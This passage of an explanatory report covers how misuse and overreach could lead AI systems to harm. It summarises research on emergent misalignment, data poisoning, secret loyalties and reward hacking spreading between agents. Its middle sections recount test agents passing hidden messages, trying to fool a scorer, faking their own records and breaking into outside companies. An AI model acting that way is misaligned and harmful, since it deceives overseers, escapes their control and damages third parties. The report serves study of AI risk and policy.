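The middle of the range may also be wider than the table suggests. A system could be very good at software but still depend on physical weapons built by people because it couldn't manufacture anything. Even a system that could build its own weapons might not have time if a rival was close behind. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that an AI is unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because people would see it, and that it might seize existing nuclear weapons instead.

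### Can the same skills protect us?

Defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find weaknesses. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If defenders repair those flaws before open-weight models catch up, a misaligned system will have fewer ways in, so the same skills that raise r in the formula could also lower it.

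Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the repair. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users had received the update. Repairs also require human work, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained emergency responders. He sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

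Defenders have a good chance of keeping up with attackers in software, where a single repair can protect millions of computers. Defensive work helps much less when an AI system has lawful access, because a system that already has permission to use a weapon doesn't need to exploit a flaw. Defensive work can even create such access, since an AI system that repairs critical software at scale needs to know where the software is weak and may need permission to change it.

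## How can human misuse create openings for misaligned systems?

A misaligned system may not need to find weapons or break out of its restrictions if people who mean harm have already helped it. For example, Grey and Segerie mention that misuse can lead to misalignment by corrupting a model's training. People could also leave a powerful agent running without supervision, or knowingly help a system that is already misaligned.

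A misuse scenario is hybrid if the outcome goes beyond what the wrongdoer wanted because the system pursued goals, or used means, that the wrongdoer did not intend. Many cases of misuse that go wrong involve only an unpredictable tool, as when a gang trains a model to write malicious software and a bug makes the software spread further than planned. If the model also starts deceiving the gang, the misuse has produced misalignment.

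### Training a model to do harm

The best evidence that harmful training can have wider effects comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, users asked for programming help and the assistant gave them insecure code without warning them. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

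In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect as insecure code by training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. The rate of misbehavior varies widely between experiments, and Wang and colleagues cite one in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

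Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from human writing, including villains. Training on harmful answers strengthens a villainous character because such a character would give those answers, and this also brings out its other traits. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehavior in the retrained models.

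Some models are far less susceptible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior outside the training subject. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result.

| Model | Average change | Change in deception |
|---|---|---|
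| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Model size made no clear difference. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. This is encouraging, but Gemma still became noticeably more deceptive, and Qwen may have changed little because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral-3-14B changed most, but it also lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence.

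Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse, at least on standard tests. After insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it on 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well. Mixing harmless material into the harmful data can also help. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), ordinary conversations made up half the training data, and only one of six retrained models showed significant emergent misalignment, at a rate of 18%.

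However, Dubiński and colleagues found that these remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On ordinary questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When asked to answer in a format that resembled code, the models gave misaligned answers 22% and 31% of the time with only 20% insecure code. Models trained on 10,000 good examples after the harmful training also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

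Emergent misalignment counts as a hybrid because someone who trains a model to write insecure code gains nothing from a model that lies to them about other things. A model that misbehaves only when its input resembles its training data is also a clear example of partial misalignment. But most of these experiments measure answers to questions, and a model that gives malicious answers may have no lasting goal and may never carry out a plan. The results therefore show that harmful training can make a model misbehave outside the task it was trained on, but not that it can produce a system that seeks power.

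### Corrupting someone else's model

A wrongdoer can also interfere with someone else's model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes two main ways to do this. The first is to plant text on the public internet and hope that a developer collects it for training. The paper calls this "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the text gets past the developer's filters or has the intended effect. The second is to corrupt the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use later in training, which usually takes an insider.

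Increasing a model's size protects it from data poisoning less than one might expect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that planting a hidden behavior took a nearly constant number of corrupted documents, even though the largest model was trained on about 43 times as much text as the smallest. Banerjee and Aarne put the number at about 250. However, today's leading models are much larger than any in the experiment, and planting a simple behavior that appears on cue is very different from planting a goal.

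An attacker might prefer a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations with such users and almost never in others. Auditors who could only converse with the models failed to find the loyalty unless they knew which politician to ask about. An AI monitor that read the training data identified corrupted examples, though less precisely when they made up only a small share of the data.

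A model with a secret loyalty is misaligned from the point of view of its developer and users, but it obeys the attacker, and as long as it works as designed, the harm is simply misuse. Banerjee and Aarne report a case from 2025 in which a security researcher planted text that later let users bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. This was also misuse, because the model did what the researcher had planned.

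A planted behavior can also spread beyond its target. A less carefully trained version of Lamerton and Roger's model encouraged extreme acts in 19% of test conversations about other politicians. Most of these cases involved politicians similar to the intended one, so an attacker might not have minded much. More careful training kept the loyalty narrow, and the most likely attackers are probably capable of it. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorists. They doubt that profit-seeking criminals would bother, since ransomware and theft pay better.

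The danger of overshooting would grow if a model could work out for itself how to serve the attacker it is secretly loyal to, because the attacker would then choose the goal but not the methods. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models cannot scheme in this way but may soon be able to. They also warn that a misaligned AI could tamper with its successor's training. A badly specified loyalty might then pass from one generation of models to the next, even after the attacker has lost control.

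Attackers could also disrupt AI systems already in use. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines state-backed hackers releasing a virus against an enemy country's financial services. The virus spreads through connected AI systems around the world, making them behave destructively and incoherently, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services. Because the AI systems malfunction without pursuing any goal, the scenario is closer to a weapon spreading beyond its target than to an AI turning on its user.

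### Leaving agents unsupervised

People can also create a dangerous system by giving an ordinary one a reckless task. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ChaosGPT, an agent that someone built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. It collected material about nuclear weapons and posted messages on Twitter, but lacked the ability to do more. If a far more capable agent had succeeded at the same task, the catastrophe would have been pure misuse, because the agent would have done what it was told.

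Vaguer instructions are more likely to produce a hybrid of misuse and misalignment. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to make as much money as possible by any means, then stops watching it. The agent takes over other people's computers to expand its operations and copies itself so that nobody can interrupt it. By then, even the fraudster may be unable to stop the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, and recommends continuous monitoring of models with advanced hacking skills.

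Such cases can be hard to classify. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes a small incident in August 2026 in which the agent removed someone from a waiting list. This was petty misuse if the user had asked for a place by any means necessary, but if the user had only asked the agent to book a class, it chose the illegal method itself.

One badly behaved agent can also lead others to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for checking its solution was wrong, so it could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who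 saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat in one experiment, 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

In the largest experiments, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, with one planted agent that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of neighbors, since agents may cheat more on some problems than on others. But the smaller experiments, which changed only what the agents saw, also showed a large effect.

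Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the rates of cheating may not apply to other models. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not, but in the networks no agents cheated on the second problem.

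If a careless or dishonest person connects a cheating agent to a shared workspace, the agent could therefore spoil the work of other people's agents. That would be a hybrid if the person only wanted their own work accepted, but not if they wanted the cheating to spread. Vaid tested only cheating on programming problems, and more serious misbehavior may not spread as easily.

### Helping a misaligned system on purpose

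A person could also knowingly help a misaligned system. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which examines systems inside the companies that build them, suggests that a few people might weaken security in return for extreme personal gain. Even one such person could give a moderately capable system access that it couldn't get by itself.

This kind of help fits the definition of a hybrid most clearly, because the system can't succeed without the helper, and the helper wants a reward rather than a catastrophe. But a sensible person should doubt that the reward will ever come, since nobody could force an AI that had taken power to keep its promise. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers the opposite kind of deal, in which people reward an early misaligned AI for helping to make later systems safe. The main difficulty there is also making a promise that the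 other side can believe.

Some people might help a misaligned system without expecting payment. Hendrycks and colleagues note that several prominent figures in AI have welcomed the idea that machines will succeed humanity, and they expect some users to demand autonomy for chatbots they have grown attached to. Holding such a view is very different from helping a system escape. If someone did want an AI to rule, the resulting takeover might be what they hoped for. Misalignment would still matter if that person had no obedient AI they could order to take power.

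There is little direct evidence about how many people would help a misaligned system. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) applies the term "AI collaborationists" even to specialists who earn large sums by replacing other people's jobs. Their behavior shows that people will let others lose out in exchange for money, but not that they would help a system that threatened everyone, including themselves.

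### Would wrongdoers keep an unreliable tool?

The main objection to these scenarios is that wrongdoers usually want obedient tools. A fraudster, for example, has no use for an agent that steals from its owner. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, on how a small group could use AI to seize power, lists an AI workforce loyal only to a few leaders among the main dangers. People planning a coup would need that loyalty, so they would have strong reasons to test their systems and discard any that disobeyed. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out, a system that passed every test could still be terrible for everyone else.

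The reply is convincing when the fault is easy to see, but weaker when a model behaves well in tests and badly later, as Dubiński and colleagues' models did. Domingues and colleagues also found that a common eight-question test detected no misalignment in models trained on insecure code, although the models had become more discriminatory. A wrongdoer who relied on that test would have missed the change. Criminals can also hardly ask a developer for help with a fault while breaking its rules.

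The number of wrongdoers also matters. In an invented example, 1,000 groups each retrain a model for harmful purposes, a tenth of the models become broadly misaligned, and testing catches 95% of those. Five misaligned models would remain in use, even though each group had only a 0.5% chance of ending up with one.

Five such models would probably not cause a catastrophe on their own. Most criminals would have to retrain open-weight models, while defenders would have stronger closed ones. A planted loyalty or a willing helper inside a leading company could involve the most capable systems, but far fewer people have that access.

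## What happens when cyber and military agents exceed their orders?

Unlike most criminals, a government can obtain the most capable AI systems and order them to attack. The attack may then go further than the government wanted. A weapon or agent exceeds its orders when it has effects outside the targets, time, place or means that someone authorized. There are several ways this can happen:

- A design flaw lets a weapon spread beyond its target.
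- People trust a system too much and act on its errors.
- An agent chooses a forbidden means of finishing its task.

Exceeding orders is misalignment only when an agent chooses forbidden means. Malicious software that copies itself onto the wrong computers is running as its programmers wrote it, and a targeting system that relies on old data may be working as its users intended. Better testing can find a design flaw, and careful review can catch a mistaken target, but an agent that works around its limits may also evade the people and software checking it.

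### Malware that spread beyond its targets

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The worm spread through USB drives and local networks, so it could reach computers with no internet connection, but it also infected many that had nothing to do with Natanz. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) counted about 100,000 infected machines by September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

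Stuxnet's designers controlled its damage much better than its spread. It did little known damage outside its target because its destructive part ran only when it found particular industrial equipment.

The NotPetya malware had no such check. In June 2017, attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread automatically from computer to computer, making data unreadable, and reached companies around the world within hours. The United States and the United Kingdom blame Russian military intelligence for the attack, but Russia denies responsibility. Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports a White House estimate of $10 billion in damage, including about $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

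It is unclear how much of NotPetya's damage the attackers intended. Some analysts suspect it was meant as a warning to foreign companies doing business in Ukraine, in which case much of the damage was within the attackers' orders. But NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests the attackers didn't fully control it.

Both programs could spread only by methods their programmers had given them, whereas an AI agent can find new ones while it works. An agent could also check its targets more carefully than fixed code can, if hitting only the right targets is one of its goals.

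### Mistaken targets in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to establish an AI system's role in a mistake. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

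Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. The deaths and the pace of the strikes are established, but AI's part in choosing the school is not.

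A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Teams can prepare targets in advance and review them in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. But a human decision adds little protection if the person sees only the same outdated data as the system. If officers approved the strike because the data described the school as a military site, they hit a target that nobody meant to authorize, without any AI system having to disobey an order.

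### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The clearest cases of agents choosing forbidden means come from companies' tests of their own models, not from state operations. In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that were supposed to have no internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail.

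Two accounts from August 2026 reconstruct the incident. One is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from an independent evaluator whose team spent six days at the company. The other is a technical report by OpenAI. The main events were these:

1. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. The first note asked for a file that an agent needed but couldn't reach.
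2. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run need not stop. The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, added protections and resumed testing on 7 July.
3. On 8 July, agents found a new way to communicate, by writing messages into the names of folders. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it.
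4. They believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained in this way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it.
5. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet. From 11 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code.
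6. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI first found evidence linking its agents to the break-in on 20 July.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also available to the public, with safeguards that the test left out.

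METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all showed interest in the scorer, and learning about it was the main goal of about 60. About 30 others were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' work, the goal that OpenAI emphasizes. OpenAI had never installed the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night.

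Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns led one agent to refuse to take part and another to veto a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked system, but METR found no agent that tried to alert a person. At least 96 agents faked small parts of the records of their own actions, apparently to test a way to fool the scorer. METR found only weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people.

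OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training had also encouraged the behavior, because agents sometimes earned a reward when they got around a broken tool by tampering with their surroundings. Such tampering became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

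The number of agents involved is better established than their motives. METR's team had more than a thousand very long records to read and delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The team found no case of the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

### The break-ins at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic described three break-ins in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each of the seven runs involved, a single agent had to capture a flag from a fictional target. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access but did not specify which systems it could attack. A configuration error had left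 the internet connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
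| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | At first called it a simulation, later recognized that it was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic judged that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had reason to think everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and it now attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

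Mythos 5 gives the strongest support for this view. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. When researchers replayed parts of the run with more realistic evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked just as readily. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

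Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to classify. Nobody had explicitly forbidden it to attack the company, and it mistook a real target for the assigned one, as an over-trusted targeting system might. Anthropic considers the behavior reckless because Opus 4.7 knew the company was real and almost never questioned whether it had permission.

Other developers had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed one in August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a configuration error at Irregular, the testing company Anthropic had also used. Willison adds that Google confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Because Irregular was involved in all these cases, they are not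 independent evidence of how often such incidents happen.

The UK's AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, so a configuration error doesn't explain what happened there. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, 19 such actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. None caused real-world harm.

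### From company tests to state operations

These incidents show that agents running on leading models can exceed their orders, but not how often a state's agents would. States and groups linked to them already use such models. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) says that China-linked groups used Claude in 2025 against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. That was misuse, and the paper doesn't suggest that Claude went beyond what the groups wanted.

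The rate of such behavior depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the situation that Mythos 5 had faced, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. Most of the 141,006 runs probably never gave the model both an obstacle and a way around it. A state's cyber agent would meet both constantly, because its job would be to break into systems on the real internet. Its operators would also have to switch off safeguards that block hacking, as the companies did in their tests.

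On the other hand, a state could give its agents clearer limits than Anthropic did. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. A military could adopt similar protections without giving up its agents' hacking skills. But instructions alone may not be enough. ExploitGym's instructions clearly limited the agents to one method, and hundreds of them ignored the limit.

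### Why conflict makes overreach more dangerous

In wartime, commanders may authorize whole classes of targets in advance, because an agent that must ask before entering each new network may lose its chance. With these broader permissions, the same overreach can do more harm. War also makes tasks harder, because opponents strengthen their defenses. AISI's testers found that Claude Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. If impossible tasks push agents toward forbidden methods, as they did at OpenAI, an agent that can't enter a military network may try a hospital or power company connected to it.

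Faster operations leave fewer chances to correct an agent. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. An order given at the start of a long mission may also have little influence by the end. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 would stop when reminded which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped at once in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since then.

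Secrecy delays the discovery that an agent has exceeded its orders. OpenAI learned that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face partly because Hugging Face published a notice about the attack, after which the two companies compared stolen credentials. Anthropic's July report covered break-ins at three organizations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. An intelligence agency running a covert operation could not easily contact a victim to compare evidence, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

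Rivalry is also likely to weaken review, for the same reasons it shortens testing. OpenAI's staff let the June run continue even though no war was under way. Automated review can help, but Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same false conclusion that everything was simulated.

Conflict could therefore make overreach more likely, and more harmful when it happens. The company tests support parts of this argument, but nobody has compared the same agents in peace and war.

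### Can ordinary security contain these agents?

Many security specialists doubt that AI hacking will lead to catastrophe. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports several of their arguments. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the break-ins seriously but sees no sound argument that AI that hacks systems will lead to AI that kills everyone. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, points out that the most capable models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers", so they can't copy themselves onto ordinary computers and keep running. Amodei had warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replies that the warning doesn't explain how such a takeover would work or escape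 law enforcement.

The incidents partly support the sceptics. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which ordinary precautions can stop. The public registry removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, and Hugging Face eventually locked the agents out. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, concludes that security fundamentals still decide the outcome. The safeguards in commercial products might also have prevented much of the damage. In every run it tested, OpenAI found that a second model reviewing the agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

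An agent can cause harm without escaping, although Tait makes a strong argument against the idea that a model could escape and survive on its own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on OpenAI's own computers, and a state would deliberately supply its agents with computers. OpenAI had taken ordinary security measures, isolating the agents and monitoring the network, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them.

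Many useful agents also cannot be isolated. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, argues that personal agents could pass messages through email and shared documents, much as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory, and that this would let a computer worm spread. Such a worm could travel as widely as NotPetya even if no programmer planned its route.

Most of the practical proposals limit what agents may do. Kok Tin Gan, head of the security company NyxLab, told PBS that the important questions are increasingly what authority an agent has and which actions need approval. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents and restrict their permissions, but lose some capability and speed by doing so. OpenAI has deliberately slowed its research to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI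 says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). A government that believes it is losing a war would find it much harder to accept a loss of capability or speed.

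## Could an AI incident be mistaken for an attack by another state?

When an AI agent strays into another country's networks, the government there has to work out whether anyone sent it. If officials wrongly conclude that a rival state did, they may retaliate. Cold War strategists worried about a similar danger, but they imagined a human culprit.

### Wars set off by a third party

Cold War theorists such as Herman Kahn used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party sets off between two powers. James Johnson, a political scientist who studies AI and nuclear strategy, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately provoke a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. No catalytic war ever happened, and many people think one is unlikely because terrorists would struggle to get a nuclear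 weapon.

Johnson argues that a provocateur no longer needs a nuclear weapon. An attacker could corrupt the data from early-warning satellites and radars, or spread fake images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move. In a "double-sided" attack, the attacker hits both states and leads each to blame the other. Johnson thinks an attack on warning systems is still beyond less capable groups, but expects AI to make it easier. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of his book on AI and nuclear weapons, points out that even states without nuclear weapons could then exploit the arsenals of others.

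A false report has already led a government minister to make a nuclear threat. In 2016, a website claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan is a nuclear power too. Israel's defense ministry said the story was fictitious, and the dispute did not escalate.

All these cases involve deliberate deception. But an AI agent could also exceed its orders, and a government could mistake the act for a rival's decision even though nobody intended a provocation. Both possibilities fall under catalytic escalation, which is escalation between two states set off by a third party or by an event that neither state ordered.

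The mistake a victim might make depends on whose AI agent caused the incident. If the agent belongs to a criminal or a company in a third country, the victim may blame the wrong state. If it belongs to the rival's own military, the victim may identify the right state but wrongly believe that it ordered an attack. Better forensic work corrects the first mistake but can reinforce the second, because it confirms that the agent came from the rival's computers.

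Researchers usually distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, defines accidental escalation as the result of a malfunction or other unplanned event. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts on purpose but doesn't expect the other to find the act so threatening. If a state retaliates for something a stray AI agent did, the escalation starts with an accident and continues with a deliberate act. James Johnson (2021) notes in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that a single path from crisis to war can involve more than one category.

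The policy paper *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025) includes a fictional conflict that nobody intends. In 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's AI command systems classify the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommend sending drones and mobilizing missile defenses. Taiwan's systems treat these moves as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missiles. A limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

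The story is an illustration, and a lot has to go wrong for it to happen. The AI systems on each side have to misread the other side, and diplomats have to fail to intervene. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so another nuclear power would presumably have to join the war, a step the scenario leaves out.

### From incident to response

A stray agent leads to war only if several things happen in turn:

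1. **Incident.** The agent does something that a state might plausibly have ordered. Crashing a radar network looks more like an attack than copying the answers to a test.
2. **Detection.** The victim notices. Many intrusions would go no further than this, since two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into in 2026 had seen nothing until the company contacted them.
3. **Attribution.** Investigators trace the intrusion to a state and conclude that its government ordered it.
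4. **Decision.** Leaders accept that conclusion and choose to retaliate instead of complaining, waiting or asking for an explanation.
5. **Response.** The other state strikes back.

Retaliation is more dangerous after an accident than after a deliberate attack. A government that ordered an attack expects some retaliation and can recognize it. But if its AI agent exceeded its instructions without the government's knowledge, the retaliation looks like unprovoked aggression.

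Attribution is difficult even when people carry out an intrusion. Investigators compare its route, tools, targets and timing, and an attacker can fake most of these. AI agents make attribution harder because agents running on the same commercial model may leave similar traces, whoever operates them. The best evidence of intent would be the agent's instructions and the record of its reasoning, but the operator holds both.

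### How a crisis changes attribution

Suppose investigators find an agent that made no attempt to hide and spent hours on worthless files. They judge these clues to be three times as likely after an accident as after an attack. If p is the probability of an attack before they consider the clues, the probability afterward is

p / (p + 3(1 − p)).

In calm times, the government might start with a 30% probability that an intrusion of this kind is an attack. The clues reduce it to 12.5%. In a crisis, it might start at 80%, and the same clues reduce it only to 57%. The government would therefore conclude that an accident is more likely in calm times and that an attack is more likely in a crisis. The clues would have to favor an accident by 28 to 1 to bring the crisis figure down to 12.5%.

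The crisis government's starting point of 80% may be reasonable, because rivals probably do attack more often in a crisis. But even if it is correct, a government that retaliated in every such case would be wrong 43% of the time, striking a rival that had not ordered an attack.

Haste can make this mistake more likely. James Johnson expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about a rival and to check the attribution of a cyberattack less rigorously. If hurried investigators found evidence that favored an accident by only 1.5 to 1, the probability of an attack would still be 73%.

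The starting probability should also depend on how often agents stray, which governments may not know. The journalist Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. These researchers are speculating about undetected cases, but if they are right, a government that judges from published incidents will underestimate how common accidents are.

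### Solar Sunrise and Olympic Destroyer

In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Iraq had an obvious motive, and some of the connections ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, also on the Persian Gulf, so officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the preparations. Investigators, who named the case Solar Sunrise, found within weeks that the intruders were two teenagers in California with help from a young Israeli hacker.

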